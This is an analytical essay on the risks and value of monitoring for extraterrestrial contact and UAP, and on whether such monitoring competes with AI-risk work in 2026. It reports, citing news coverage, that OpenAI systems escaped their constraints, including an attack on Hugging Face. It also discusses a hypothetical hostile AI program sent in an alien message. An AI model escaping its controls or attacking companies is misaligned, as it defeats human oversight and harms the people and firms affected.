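An extraterrestrial signal would leave plenty of time to investigate and respond. If it came from a planet 50 light years away, sending a question and receiving an answer would take 100 years, and astronomers everywhere could check the source for as long as it kept transmitting. An object crossing the solar system stays within reach of telescopes for months. But a sighting near the Earth may last only minutes, so investigators have to work with whatever the nearest camera or radar recorded.

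### Routes to benefit and harm

Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman's *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (2011) gives the broadest list of possible outcomes. They count any effect on humanity as contact, including the mere discovery that extraterrestrials exist. They expect that discovery to be a modest benefit, comparable to learning that the Earth goes round the Sun. A cooperative civilisation could help us more by teaching us science or explaining how it avoided destroying itself.

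Contact could also leave us no better or worse off. Extraterrestrials might be hiding, or broadcasting nothing of interest. Astronomers might receive a signal they could not decode and disagree for years about whether it was a message. The dispute could offset whatever people gained from the discovery.

Harm from contact could be deliberate or accidental. A selfish civilisation might want our resources. One that valued all civilisations equally might still destroy ours if it thought we would expand and wipe out others. Visitors who meant well could bring a disease, though their biology may be too different from ours for it to infect anyone. A civilisation could also lose control of an artificial intelligence or self-replicating probes, which might then reach us. A message alone could do damage if it contained something like a computer virus or instructions for a dangerous device.

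Baum and colleagues think extraterrestrials would probably be far more advanced than we are, because humans have had radio for only about a century and any civilisation we meet is likely to be much older. The outcome of contact would then depend mostly on what they wanted. A civilisation that grew exponentially would probably have filled the galaxy by now or collapsed, so those that remain may have learned to limit what they consume, which is some reason for optimism. But a civilisation could also expand as fast as it sustainably can and consume everything in its way.

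The paper describes more harmful scenarios than beneficial ones but assigns them no probabilities. The count doesn't show how likely harm is, because it is easy to list many ways that almost anything could kill people.

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, classify the risks by possible answers to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other intelligent life in such a large and old universe. We may be alone, others may exist unobserved, or they may already be here, and each answer implies different dangers.

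They rank the first possibility, that nobody else exists, as the worst. If it is true, something may regularly destroy civilisations at about our stage, and ours could be next. It is odd to call this a risk of contact, and telescopes would not reduce it. The lack of signals may equally mean that life hardly ever begins, in which case we have already passed the obstacle.

They rank a hostile message next. A distant AI could transmit lessons in a simple language, an offer of advanced technology as bait, the design of a computer, and a program to run on it. If people ran the program, it could take over and use the Earth to send the message onwards. They therefore consider listening riskier than sending. Our transmissions have reached only the nearest stars, but a powerful enough message could reach us from perhaps a billion light years away, a region with up to 10 billion times as many stars.

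The argument holds only if such an AI exists, its makers can compress it into a transmission we could receive, and somebody here would build and run it. The last condition is the most plausible, because thousands of people could try if astronomers published the message. Publication would also let other astronomers check that the signal was real, so any rule about openness has a drawback in this scenario.

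Turchin and Denkenberger consider a conventional alien invasion very unlikely. Civilisations could differ in age by billions of years, so if aliens came once, at a random moment in the Earth's history, the chance of their coming this century would be about 1 in 40 million.

### Searches for signals

SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, looks for technosignatures, which are observable signs of nonhuman technology. Astronomers began listening with radio telescopes in 1960. NASA started a large survey in 1992 that cost about $12 million a year, but Congress ended it a year later after Senator Richard Bryan ridiculed it as a "Great Martian Chase".

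Private donors have paid for most of the work since then. The largest project, Breakthrough Listen, began in 2015, when the investor Yuri Milner promised it $100 million over ten years. It has not found a confirmed signal.

In 2019 a telescope in Australia recorded the Breakthrough Listen project's best-known candidate for an extraterrestrial signal, a narrow radio signal that seemed to come from Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. It appeared when the telescope pointed at the star and vanished when it pointed away, as a signal from the star would. The team then found similar signals in its records, at related frequencies, that could not have come from the star. It concluded in 2021 that human electronics had caused them all.

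Decades without a detected signal are weaker evidence that no one is transmitting than they seem, because searches have covered only a tiny part of the possible combinations of direction, distance, frequency, strength and time. In 2018 the astronomer Jason Wright and two colleagues compared the part covered so far to a hot tub of water taken from the world's oceans. However, that comparison gives equal weight to every combination, including extremely faint signals. The searches provide stronger evidence against powerful transmitters near the Sun that point at us all the time.

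### 3I/ATLAS as a disputed alarm

An asteroid survey, not a search for aliens, found the disputed object of 2025. On 1 July the survey's telescope in Chile detected 3I/ATLAS, which was moving too fast for the Sun's gravity to hold it and so must have come from another star. Other telescopes soon saw a cloud of gas and dust around it, as they would around a comet.

Avi Loeb, who suggested that the interstellar object 3I/ATLAS might be alien technology, pointed to several oddities. One was that it travelled in the opposite direction to the planets, on a path within about 5 degrees of the plane in which they orbit. About 1 in 500 objects arriving from random directions would do this.

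If one interstellar object in a million is artificial, and every artificial one would follow a path like this, the alignment raises the chance that 3I/ATLAS is artificial to about 1 in 2,000. But if only one artificial object in 1,000 would look so much like a comet, while nearly every natural one would, its appearance lowers that chance to about 1 in 2 million, which is below the original one in a million.

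The coincidence is also less impressive if people went looking for oddities. If they check 50 independent properties of an ordinary comet, and each has a 1% chance of seeming strange, the chance that at least one will is about 40%. Loeb's critics would have had a weaker objection if he had listed the relevant properties before the object arrived.

Loeb replied that scientists should keep every explanation open until there is enough data to choose between them. That is reasonable advice for observing 3I/ATLAS, but it does not make the explanations equally likely. By the end of 2025, NASA had publicly said that it was a comet, and Breakthrough Listen had observed it with a radio telescope and detected no transmission.

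After 3I/ATLAS, Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb (2025), in *From Extraterrestrial Microbes to Alien Intelligence*, want missions ready to meet some of the new interstellar objects that they expect astronomers to discover every few months over the coming decade. When 3I/ATLAS came closest to the Sun, on 29 October, it was on the far side of the Sun, so telescopes on Earth missed its brightest phase, and no spacecraft was waiting to intercept it.

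The European Space Agency is building Comet Interceptor, which will wait in space for a suitable target and could visit an interstellar object if one came within reach, so the claim that nobody has funded such a mission is slightly too strong. A probe like this would be worth having even if every interstellar object is natural, because it could sample material from another planetary system. The dispute over 3I/ATLAS is therefore a stronger reason to improve instruments than to raise an alarm.

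### Unidentified objects near the Earth

The American government has put most of its effort into sightings on or near Earth, which officials now call unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP) instead of UFOs. In 2022 the Pentagon created the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) to collect and explain reports of them.

| | May 2023 to June 2024 | June 2024 to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 757 | 319 |
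| Cases resolved, including older ones | 118 | 370 |
| Resolved cases with an ordinary explanation | All | All |

The first column comes from AARO's *Consolidated Annual Report on UAP* (2024) and the second from AARO's *FY2025 Consolidated Annual Report on UAP*. Many of the objects were balloons, birds or drones. According to MeriTalk's *AARO Expands Analytic Capabilities to Improve UAP Case Resolution*, 238 of the 370 cases resolved in the later period were satellites reflecting sunlight. Analysts could identify these only after building three-dimensional models of where the satellites and witnesses were. A better method therefore gave ordinary explanations for some sightings that had looked mysterious for years.

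Over the two periods, AARO resolved 488 cases and found nothing extraordinary. Analysts solve the easy cases first, so we can infer little from these results about the cases that remain. If the resolved cases were a random sample, the rule of three that nuclear forecasters used would suggest that fewer than about 0.6% of reports are extraordinary, or at most 11 of the 1,870 reports the office held in May 2025.

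Those cases mostly lack data. MeriTalk reports that AARO archived 191 of them because it had too little information to judge them. EconoTimes' *U.S. UAP Research Faces Data Gaps as Department of War Releases Records* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a NASA-commissioned study, which called for better sensor records. In remarks carried by the 315th Airlift Wing, an Air Force unit, AARO's director, Jon Kosloski, says that a very small percentage of reports are potentially anomalous and need a lot of work. He adds that his office has found no verifiable evidence of extraterrestrials.

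Many Americans suspect that the evidence exists but is hidden. AARO reviewed the historical records and found no sign that the government or any company had alien technology, according to Roll Call's *No evidence of extraterrestrial technology, report finds* (2024). Some of the secret programmes that witnesses described did not exist, and others were real military projects unrelated to aliens. A second volume of the review is still missing. *AARO public UFO reporting tool “should go live soon”* (Laslo, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand was pressing Kosloski for that volume and for a delayed website where the public could report sightings.

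President Trump has ordered the release of old UFO files. The first batch appeared on 8 May 2026, and Kluger counted more than 450 reports in the first four batches. CBS News' *Pentagon releases more UFO files, including documents on secretive military program* (2026) reported that the sixth, in September, included papers on a secretive military programme that studied aerospace threats. The eighth, released on 20 November, contains a video of an object near a Navy ship in the Middle East and a 1952 CIA report on hundreds of "flying saucer" sightings, according to Richardson's *Pentagon releases eighth batch of declassified UFO files* (2026). The Pentagon is already preparing another batch, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Publishes Eighth Release of Declassified UFO Files on WAR.GOV/UFO* (2026).

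Officials label these cases unresolved because investigators lacked the evidence to identify the object. The News International's *US Department of war releases seventh batch of UAP documents* makes this point about the October files. Publishing the files lets outsiders test the government's explanations, but it can't supply the distance, speed or second camera angle that nobody recorded in 1952.

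### The UAP Science Advisory Council

In June 2026 the White House set up a council of outside scientists, chaired by Loeb, to help AARO and the intelligence agencies. DefenseScoop's *New science advisory council forms* (2026) lists the council's members, whose fields range from oceanography and instrumentation to anthropology. They include Michael Shermer, a well-known sceptic, and Tim Gallaudet, a retired rear admiral who says the United States has recovered crashed craft.

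The council first asked the Pentagon for more than 50 videos, images and documents (CBS News, *Harvard professor known for controversial alien theories*). It hopes to publish in peer-reviewed journals (Kovac, 2026, *The White House goes all in on aliens*). In August it supported legal protection, including immunity where necessary, for officials who share what they know about alleged non-human technology. Immunity might bring such technology to light if it exists, but otherwise the offer will add to the already plentiful testimony without producing any new measurements.

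Loeb says he starts from the assumption that people made the objects. Steve Desch, an astrophysicist at Arizona State University, told CBS News that Loeb uses flawed methods and that his appointment casts doubt on the whole effort. The council meets in private, so outsiders can judge its work only if it publishes the data along with its conclusions.

Turchin and Denkenberger take exotic possibilities seriously, but they doubt that UFOs are spaceships. They observe that people in the nineteenth century explained strange lights as airships built by an unknown inventor, and that earlier generations saw angels. They also think a large ship would be impractical for crossing interstellar space. They are more worried that people who control nuclear weapons might misinterpret an ordinary object.

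### Plans for responding to a detection

In 1989, the International Academy of Astronautics, a society of space specialists, adopted a declaration of principles for handling possible extraterrestrial signals. Under the declaration, anyone who thinks they have found a signal should first get other observatories to confirm it, then tell the scientific community, the public and the United Nations. Nobody should reply before international consultation. The academy shortened and updated the text in 2010.

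A task group began another revision in 2022, presented a draft at a conference in Milan in 2024, and published a revised declaration in 2025. It wanted to allow for new search methods, the larger number of countries that now take part, and the speed at which rumours spread online. Astronomers might have had weeks to check a signal in private in 1989, but a rumour could now reach millions of people before they had checked it with a second telescope.

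The declaration is voluntary and binds no government. Anyone with a large enough transmitter could ignore it. It also lacks numerical thresholds like those that trigger asteroid alerts.

The University of St Andrews opened a SETI Post-Detection Hub in 2022 to work on the questions the declaration leaves open. Its researchers study how to decode a message, how it might affect society, and what law would apply. The hub is an academic group, so it can offer advice but cannot enforce it.

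Scientists have also devised scales for rating claims. The Rio scale multiplies the importance of a claimed detection, from 0 to 10, by its credibility, from 0 to 1. A claim that would rate 8 if true but has a credibility of 0.01 scores only 0.08. If other observatories raised its credibility to 0.5, it would score 4. The score is similar to an expected loss, so a sensational claim does not score high unless it is also credible.

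Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb proposed another scale, for interstellar objects, and Loeb gave 3I/ATLAS a 4 out of 10. Most comet specialists would have given it a 0. Ratings of strangeness depend much more on the rater than Torino scale ratings of asteroids do.

Governments have done less in public. British officials drafted a document on the discovery of life beyond Earth but shelved it in 2024. According to the New York Sun's *Disclosure Day*, Jennice Vilhauer, a psychologist on Loeb's council, claims that the US government has prepared for the confirmation of "non-human intelligence".

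Vilhauer says council members heard about the plan at a meeting on 31 August at the office of the Director of National Intelligence. *SUA ar fi pregătit planul pentru contactul cu extratereștrii*, a Romanian article, gives the fullest description of her account. She says the United States would try to coordinate the international response. Nobody has published the plan, so it isn't known what would activate it, which agency would be in charge, or whether it covers the public's reaction. Loeb also attended the meeting but told David that he could not disclose what was said (*The US government is 'sincere in its efforts to understand UAP'*, 2026).

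This is one member's account of a private briefing. Even if it is accurate, it is not evidence that officials expect contact, because governments plan for many events they think unlikely. Vilhauer herself says that having a plan does not mean anyone has confirmed alien life.

### The case for doing more

Eldadi and colleagues argue that the search for extraterrestrial intelligence is underfunded compared with the search for microbes. NASA spends about $65 million a year on astrobiology. It also expects to spend over $10 billion in the next two decades on the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope that will search about 25 planets for gases produced by life. That averages at least $500 million a year, or 50 times the annual funding promised for Breakthrough Listen.

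They also argue that technology could be easier to find than microbes. It can spread from star to star, and a machine on an airless world might survive for hundreds of millions of years after its makers died. A narrow radio signal would be hard to mistake for a natural one, whereas gases that might point to microbes, such as methane, can also come from rocks.

The comparison with the observatory exaggerates the imbalance. Industry changes a planet's atmosphere, so a telescope that measures the atmospheres of distant planets might also detect a civilisation like ours, and it will serve many other kinds of astronomy. Counting only the time the observatory spends looking for life would still leave an imbalance, but a smaller one.

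Surveys show that belief in extraterrestrial intelligence is common among astrobiologists as well as the public. Eldadi and colleagues cite a 2021 Pew Research Center poll in which 65% of Americans thought it existed. In a survey of astrobiologists, 86.6% thought that extraterrestrial life was likely, 67.4% that complex life was, and 58.2% that intelligent life was.

These surveys covered the whole universe, so a civilisation in another galaxy would make the 58.2% right even if it never affected us. Astrobiologists may also be more optimistic than other scientists, since people who expect to find nothing are less likely to enter the field. The results support searching, but they don't give the yearly chance of contact that a funder would need.

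David reports a July 2026 Gallup poll in which 37% of Americans thought some UFOs were alien spacecraft, while 49% thought human activity or nature explained them all. The share with no opinion had risen to 13%, from 7% in 2019. Most respondents (78%) thought the government knew more than it was saying, which gives officials a reason to investigate sightings openly, whatever their cause.

Eldadi and colleagues think officials have worried too much about panic. In one study, about a quarter of Americans expected widespread fear after contact, but over 60% thought they would cope themselves. People often believe others are more easily frightened than they are themselves. Many Americans, Britons and Germans already think aliens exist, and society has not broken down. This is encouraging, but people are poor at predicting how they would react to something that has never happened. A vague belief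 in aliens is also easier to live with than confirmation that one is nearby.

In January 2026 Helen McCaw, a former analyst at the Bank of England, urged the Bank's governor to prepare for an announcement by the American government that alien life exists. She feared that investors would no longer know how to value assets, that prices would swing wildly, and that people might rush to withdraw money from banks. A mistaken announcement could have the same effect if enough people believed it.

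### The case against

No one has confirmed a detection, so there is no base rate. Eldadi and colleagues reply that the universe contains about 10^22 habitable planets and that it would be extraordinary if ours were the only one with technology. But we cannot judge that without knowing how often technology arises on habitable planets. If it arises on one in 10^12, the universe contains 10 billion civilisations, but if it arises on one in 10^24, we are probably alone. Nobody has evidence that excludes either figure.

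Whether we hear from other civilisations depends as much on their distance as on their number. Turchin and Denkenberger expect less than one civilisation per galaxy. If they are right, the universe could contain many civilisations and we might still never hear from any of them.

The existing data are also weak, and more reports of the same kind won't help much. Eldadi and colleagues say this reasoning is circular, because nobody can find strong evidence without money to look for it. They object to Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and say that claims need enough funding to test them. This is a fair complaint about ridicule, which did help to end NASA's programme. However, the rule is about how much evidence should change someone's mind, and a lack of funding to collect more doesn't make the existing evidence stronger.

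One argument for searching for extraterrestrial civilisations is that governments have spent heavily on trying to detect dark matter without success, whereas we know of at least one technological civilisation, our own. Physicists would answer that the motions of galaxies already need an explanation, whether that is dark matter or a different law of gravity. Astronomers have made no similar observation that they can explain only with aliens.

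The hardest objection to answer is that we could do little about hostile visitors. If Baum and colleagues are right that any visitors would be much more advanced than we are, we might be unable to defend ourselves even with a warning. We could respond usefully in milder cases, for example by confirming a signal, handling a suspicious message carefully, or calming people after a false claim.

Supporters of monitoring also tend to gain from it. Eldadi and Loeb, who wrote the paper on underfunding, both now sit on the White House council. Their interest is no reason to dismiss their arguments, since specialists in every field ask for more money for their own subject, but a funder should also consult people outside the field.

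### Break-even tests for observing and planning

Observing, planning a response and sending messages have different costs and benefits, so a single verdict on "contact" would be misleading. The table applies the earlier break-even test to observing and planning, using illustrative costs and gains.

| Activity | Cost per year | Gain if it succeeds | Yearly chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening for signals, for the knowledge | $10 million | $1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |
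| Watching for a hostile arrival | $10 million | $1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Identifying objects near the Earth | $10 million | $100 million | 1 in 10 |
| Planning a response to a claim | $200,000 | $100 million | 1 in 500 |

Listening is mainly a scientific project, because a signal from a distant star would rarely warn of anything people could prevent. Valuing a detection at $1 trillion assumes that learning we are not alone would be worth $125 to each of the world's 8 billion people. If it were worth only $1.25 each, the yearly chance of success would have to be 1 in 1,000 to justify the cost. After 66 years of unsuccessful searching, the rule of three puts that chance below about 4.5%, so listening could be either an excellent investment or a waste. The result depends on how common nearby civilisations are, which the search is partly meant to find out.

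Watching for a hostile arrival fails the test by a wide margin on the available estimate, which puts the chance at 1 in 40 million per century, or about 1 in 4 billion per year. If an arrival caused the same $100 trillion loss as in the earlier example, and a warning averted 1% of it, the programme would be worth $250 a year.

A value of $100 trillion is arguably far too low for the loss of humanity. Valuing 8 billion lives at $10 million each raises the loss to $80,000 trillion and the benefit to $200,000 a year, which is still only a fiftieth of the cost. The spending would break even only if a warning let people prevent half of the loss. The estimate of 1 in 4 billion could easily be wrong, but even at a thousand times that chance, people would have to prevent one part in 2,000 of the loss. The most important question is whether a warning would be of any use, and nobody has proposed a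 defence against a much more advanced attacker that would prevent even that small share.

Monitoring can cost much less if it uses a telescope that somebody else has already paid for. Asteroid surveys find interstellar objects anyway, and a few nights of extra observations would cost thousands of dollars rather than millions. Astronomers would also learn about comets from those observations, which could justify making them even if there were no chance of finding aliens.

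The value of identifying objects near the Earth also depends on ordinary benefits, such as preventing accidents and intrusions. MeriTalk describes an unresolved AARO case that involved about 100 objects in the air and two vessels, probably without crews, near Navy personnel off the coast of Virginia. The Navy would want to know who sent them even if it were certain that humans had. If better identification prevented one $100 million accident or intrusion every ten years, a programme costing $10 million a year would break even. Whether it does depends on how often sightings turn out to be drones or hazards to aircraft, and on whether the military would have identified them without a special office.

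Planning is cheap enough that it could be worthwhile even if aliens never appear. Suppose that a widely believed claim of contact, true or false, would cost $10 billion through panic selling and bank withdrawals, and that a plan would prevent 1% of that loss. The plan would more than recover its cost if such claims occurred more often than once in 500 years. That seems plausible, with hundreds of government files online and a White House council at work.

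The weak point is the assumption that a special plan would prevent 1% of the loss. Central banks already have ways to stop a bank run, and they would use them whether it started with rumours of aliens or of bad loans. If a special plan would prevent only a further 0.01% of the loss, claims of alien contact would have to occur once every five years for the plan to be worthwhile. A short document naming who would check a claim and who would speak to the public would probably be worthwhile, but a large standing organisation would not.

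### Whether to send messages

A transmission costs little once someone has built the transmitter, so the decision to send one depends mainly on the possible benefit and harm. Suppose a hostile response would do humanity 100 times as much harm as a helpful reply would do good. Sending a message is worthwhile only if a helpful reply is more than 100 times as likely as a hostile response. Baum and colleagues' scenarios include both outcomes, but without probabilities nobody can say whether a helpful reply is likely enough.

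Supporters of sending messages to extraterrestrials argue that it adds little danger, because radio and television signals have been leaking into space for about a century. They add that any civilisation able to attack us could probably also detect the oxygen in our atmosphere, which has been visible for hundreds of millions of years without provoking an attack. But oxygen is a sign of life, not of technology, and our radio leakage has reached only the nearest stars. A powerful beam could also be detected at distances where the leakage is too faint. The added danger depends on whether a message would reach anyone who did not already know about us.

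The long delay before any reply doesn't settle whether to send messages. A message to a planet 100 light years away could not bring an answer for 200 years, and at a discount rate of 3% a year, anything that happened then would count about 1/370 as much as if it happened today. But discounting reduces harm and benefit by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same.

Baum and colleagues recommend that early messages contain only simple mathematics and leave out human biology, which an enemy could use to design a weapon. They would also like a formal risk analysis before anyone sends more. A stronger reason for caution than biological weapons is that a message can't be recalled once sent, while a delay of 50 years would matter little in an exchange that takes centuries.

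## Whether monitoring for contact would draw attention from AI risk

A programme to watch for extraterrestrial contact would take money, staff or time from work on AI risk only if somebody had to choose between the two. A donor may have to choose which to fund, a specialist which to work on, and a minister which to spend time on. The programme could also do harm without any such choice, if people found warnings about AI harder to believe because they associated them with warnings about aliens.

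### Money

The break-even tests for contact assumed that a modest monitoring programme would cost $10 million a year. The world spent about $1.0 to $1.45 billion on AI risk in 2025, so taking the full $10 million from that spending would cut it by 0.7 to 1%. Governments supplied $100 to $200 million of the total, and taking the full amount from their AI safety budgets would cut those budgets by 5 to 10%.

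Monitoring for contact would take money from AI risk only if someone controlled both budgets and thought of them as alternatives. The Pentagon pays for its own UAP office, and private donors pay for most searches for radio signals. A large funder of AI safety is the most likely to face a direct choice, but much of the money for AI safety comes from the effective altruism movement, which has shown little interest in aliens. The EA Forum's page *Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena (UAP)* lists seven posts, none later than August 2024. Two are general lists of ideas, and Magnus Vinding wrote four of the other five.

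How much money monitoring would take from AI risk depends more on how the funder divides its budget than on what the programme costs. As in the earlier allocation example, an equal split would take far more from AI than a split by weight.

### Skilled people

A machine-learning specialist could train software to pick out strange objects in sensor data, or could test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. According to MeriTalk's *ODNI Launches Interagency UAP Governance Board*, the 15 members of the UAP Science Advisory Council include experts in artificial intelligence and data analytics.

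The council probably takes little of its members' time, because they have other jobs. One member, Ben Lamm, runs a company that is trying to recreate extinct species. If two AI experts each gave the council two days a month, that would total 48 days a year, about a fifth of one person's working year. They might not otherwise have spent those days on AI risk.

A full-time programme would need more people. At $250,000 a person, $10 million would pay for 40 staff. If a quarter of them had skills that AI safety organisations wanted, that would be ten people, a tenth of a cohort at the training programme MATS. Some of the ten would otherwise have worked in astronomy or for technology companies, so AI safety would lose fewer than ten. Even so, the programme could take a larger share of the field's experienced researchers than of its money.

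### Officials' time in 2026

Budgets for AI safety have grown quickly, but senior officials' time is still limited. Deputies can prepare papers and make routine decisions, but they can't always settle a dispute between two agencies or decide whether an ambiguous warning should go to the president. If the same official has to make such decisions about two hazards, the hazards compete for that official's time even when both are well funded.

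In 2026 the American government gave one person responsibilities for both UAP and AI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, set up a UAP Governance Board that first met on 17 June. According to MeriTalk, the board coordinates the release of old files and investigations by the intelligence agencies, the military and the police. Jay Clayton became director on 3 August, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026), four weeks before Loeb's council met at his office. On 4 October President Trump confirmed that Clayton would also lead the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force on AI. The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026) notes that Clayton has no background in the technology industry, so he presumably had a lot to learn.

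The AI job is demanding. The Standard's *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar, to head task force* reports that the task force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. If the 120 days run from its first meeting on 15 October, the report is due around 12 February 2027.

Clayton has delegated much of the work. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* says that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, will lead a study of the risks, and that three other officials will run committees on reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Clayton and the National Cyber Director lead a group that will carry out the voluntary safety accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department investigates UAP and publishes the files, is also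 on the task force, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

As a rough calculation, suppose someone in Clayton's position works 60 hours a week, or about 1,030 hours in 120 days, and gives five hours a week to AI, or about 86 hours. A monthly UAP meeting that took three hours with preparation would use 12 hours over that period. If all 12 came from his AI work, he would spend 14% less time on AI. If they came evenly from all his duties, he would spend about one hour, or 1%, less on it. Clayton's diary isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth, or whether he spends any time on UAP at all.

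More junior staff do spend time on it. The Pentagon says its review of UFO files involves "tens of millions" of records, according to Hindustan Times' *‘UFO files a distraction…’*. Reading 10 million records at one a minute would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 90 people working for a year. Software could presumably sort most of them, though.

Members of Congress add to the workload. In November five of them gave the Defense Intelligence Agency two weeks to respond to a demand for six withheld documents (IBTimes UK, *Congress Demands Six Withheld UFO Files*, 2026). IBTimes UK's *Rep. Eric Burlison Issues Preservation Request for Records* (2026) reports that on 2 December one of the five, Eric Burlison, announced 13 more requests to preserve records about two alleged materials. Archivists and security reviewers probably do most of this work, and few of them would otherwise work on AI.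 The requests concern the government's past actions, so they would continue even if nobody monitored the sky.

### Hearings and public concern

A congressional committee can hold a limited number of hearings, and its chair chooses their topics. *Comer wants another public UFO hearing before January* (Laslo, 2026) reports that the chair of the House Oversight Committee was still trying in November to arrange another UFO hearing, but that witnesses had declined. The Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and their oversight agenda for 2027 does not mention UFOs, according to *Ask a Pol post-election guide* (Laslo, 2026).

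The Democrats had also drafted a plan for a separate House committee on UAP, according to Cybernews' *Democrats plan UFO disclosure committee as Trump trust wanes*. A separate committee would leave the Oversight Committee's calendar free for other subjects, including AI, but the new committee's members would still have to make time for its work. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Reportedly Prepare UFO Disclosure Committee* says the proposed committee's membership and formal powers were unclear.

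Politicians who complain that UAP and other issues compete for attention have named issues other than AI. Cybernews' *One big question remains as UFO disclosure push survives midterms* (2026) reports that Burlison warned before the election that a Democratic Congress would investigate the Trump administration and neglect UAP. When the first UFO files came out in May, the former congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene called them a "shiny object" to distract Americans from war, high petrol prices and the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The podcast host Joe Rogan similarly suggested that they were a distraction from the war in Iran. IBTimes UK's *Is Donald Trump's UFO Disclosure a Distraction?* points out that there is no evidence Trump timed the release to distract the public.

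Concern about AI grew in Washington between May and November, even as the Pentagon released eight batches of UFO files. The Korea Times reports that voters were pressing lawmakers to slow AI down, partly because OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints several times, beginning with a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UFO news may have slowed the growth in concern, but other news is unlikely to draw much attention away from an AI attack on a real company.

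Public interest in aliens also doesn't depend on monitoring programmes. Steven Spielberg's film *Disclosure Day*, about a government cover-up of alien visits, took $94 million worldwide in its opening weekend in June, according to Kluger. A small office that analysed sensor data would add little to that interest.

None of this evidence measures displacement, so it is unclear whether UAP and AI competed for hearings or coverage in 2026. A researcher could start by counting the hours each congressional committee gave to each subject before and after the first release in May. The researcher could also compare news coverage of AI risk, or web searches for it, in the three days after each batch of files with the level in ordinary three-day periods.

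But if coverage of AI risk typically varies by 30% from one three-day period to the next, a comparison of just eight batches could reliably detect only a fall of about 30% or more. And if Greene is right that officials chose the dates to bury other news, the days after a release would have been unusual even without it.

### Credibility

People who want governments to take AI risk seriously have a reason to avoid being associated with UFO enthusiasts. A minister with no time to study either subject may judge a warning partly by who else is giving warnings. If a report lists loss of control of AI beside alien invasion, the minister may dismiss both. If spending on AI risk fell by 1% as a result, the loss would be $10 to $14.5 million a year, which could be more than the programme costs.

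Politicians think that talking about UFOs can hurt them. Kluger reports that speakers at a forum on Capitol Hill in June acknowledged they were risking their reputations. Representative André Carson described himself as black, Muslim and from a district in Indiana, "and now you want to talk about UAPs?" This is evidence of a stigma on UFOs, but not that the stigma spreads to other risks.

Searches for dangerous asteroids were also ridiculed before they became respectable, and supporters of monitoring can cite them as a precedent. But asteroid researchers could point to the comet that struck Jupiter, and they could count asteroids. Research on contact has neither advantage, so it may never become respectable in the same way.

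The stigma on UFOs may be fading anyway. Cybernews takes the re-election of four prominent advocates of UFO disclosure as a sign of this, though sitting members of Congress usually win and one of the four won by only 1%. Warnings about AI also depend less on the reputation of whoever gives them than they did in 2014, because officials can now judge the risk from incidents such as an AI system breaking into a company.

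Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reported on 19 October that Clayton's first weeks of work on the AI task force had been received mostly well in Washington, although his office was also hosting the UAP council. The Democrats who criticised the task force said that it had no authorisation from Congress and might be a public-relations exercise. This is weak evidence that hosting the council does not harm the reception of AI work, because it covers only two weeks and many people in Washington may not have connected the two subjects.

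Any damage probably depends on who runs the programme and what they claim. Radio astronomers who publish their data carry much less stigma than someone like Burlison, who says he visited what he believed was "Hangar 18", which the Air Force says does not exist at the base in question. Vinding compares careful and reckless discussion of UFOs to quantum physics and "quantum healing". He thinks that reckless claims drive careful people away from the subject, leaving more of it to people who don't mind such claims. If he is right, a programme run by sceptical scientists would reduce the stigma, provided they could resist pressure to claim more than they had found.

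### Whether planning for contact could help with AI

Planning for contact might also help people working on AI risk. In both cases, people may have to deal with a capable non-human agent and infer its aims from its behaviour, and the early evidence may be ambiguous. An astronomer with a strange signal and a company whose AI system seems to have escaped its controls both need to check the evidence, decide whom to tell and avoid causing panic over a mistake. According to CNA, the White House has asked Emil Michael, who leads the task force's committee on reporting, to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches. The astronomers' declaration on possible signals serves a similar purpose.

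The overlap is greatest in Turchin and Denkenberger's scenario of a message that contains a hostile computer program. Anyone studying the program would need to run it where it couldn't reach other machines, and AI companies face the same problem when they test a dangerous model.

One reader of Vinding's work on UFOs argued that if UFOs turn out to be nothing unusual, the belief in them among many senior military officers and even presidents is a reason to expect people to mismanage nuclear weapons and AI as well. This is a reason to study how officials have handled UFO reports. Such a study would cost very little and need no telescopes.

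However, the two problems differ in ways that limit what one can teach about the other. Researchers can rerun a copy of an AI system under different conditions and read records of what it did, but they can't repeat a two-minute sighting over the sea. AI companies also have real incidents to learn from. If a government exercise has room for six scenarios, all about AI, replacing one with a scenario about aliens gives up a sixth of the practice on AI. That is worth doing only if the alien scenario teaches something that another AI breach would not. The most convincing sign of a benefit would be an AI safety team choosing to pay for contact planning from its own budget.

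### How real visitors would change priorities

Vinding argued in 2024 that UFOs deserve attention because strong evidence of visitors would change what people who want to do good should work on. He considers what would follow if some UFOs were the work of an intelligence far more powerful than humanity, but does not claim that visitors are here.

If they were, Vinding argues, the visitors would probably control the long-term future of our part of the universe, and they would stop humanity from becoming powerful enough to threaten them. People would then have less influence over the distant future than longtermists hope, but their influence over the next few decades would be much the same. Work that helps people soon would therefore become more important relative to work for the distant future, though he thinks the change might be modest. Human extinction would also matter less for the long-run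 future, because humanity would not have controlled most of it anyway.

He adds that slightly influencing the visitors might be the best way to affect the distant future, because even a small change in what such a powerful intelligence did could have large effects. Understanding its motives would become a top priority and could affect what kinds of AI systems people should build.

The argument weakens the longtermist case for reducing AI risk, but not the case based on people alive today. Visitors who would not tolerate a rival might eventually stop an AI system that escaped human control, but they might not act until it had killed everyone. A government that works on catastrophic risks to protect its own citizens, as Shulman and Thornley recommend, would therefore have little reason to do less about AI.

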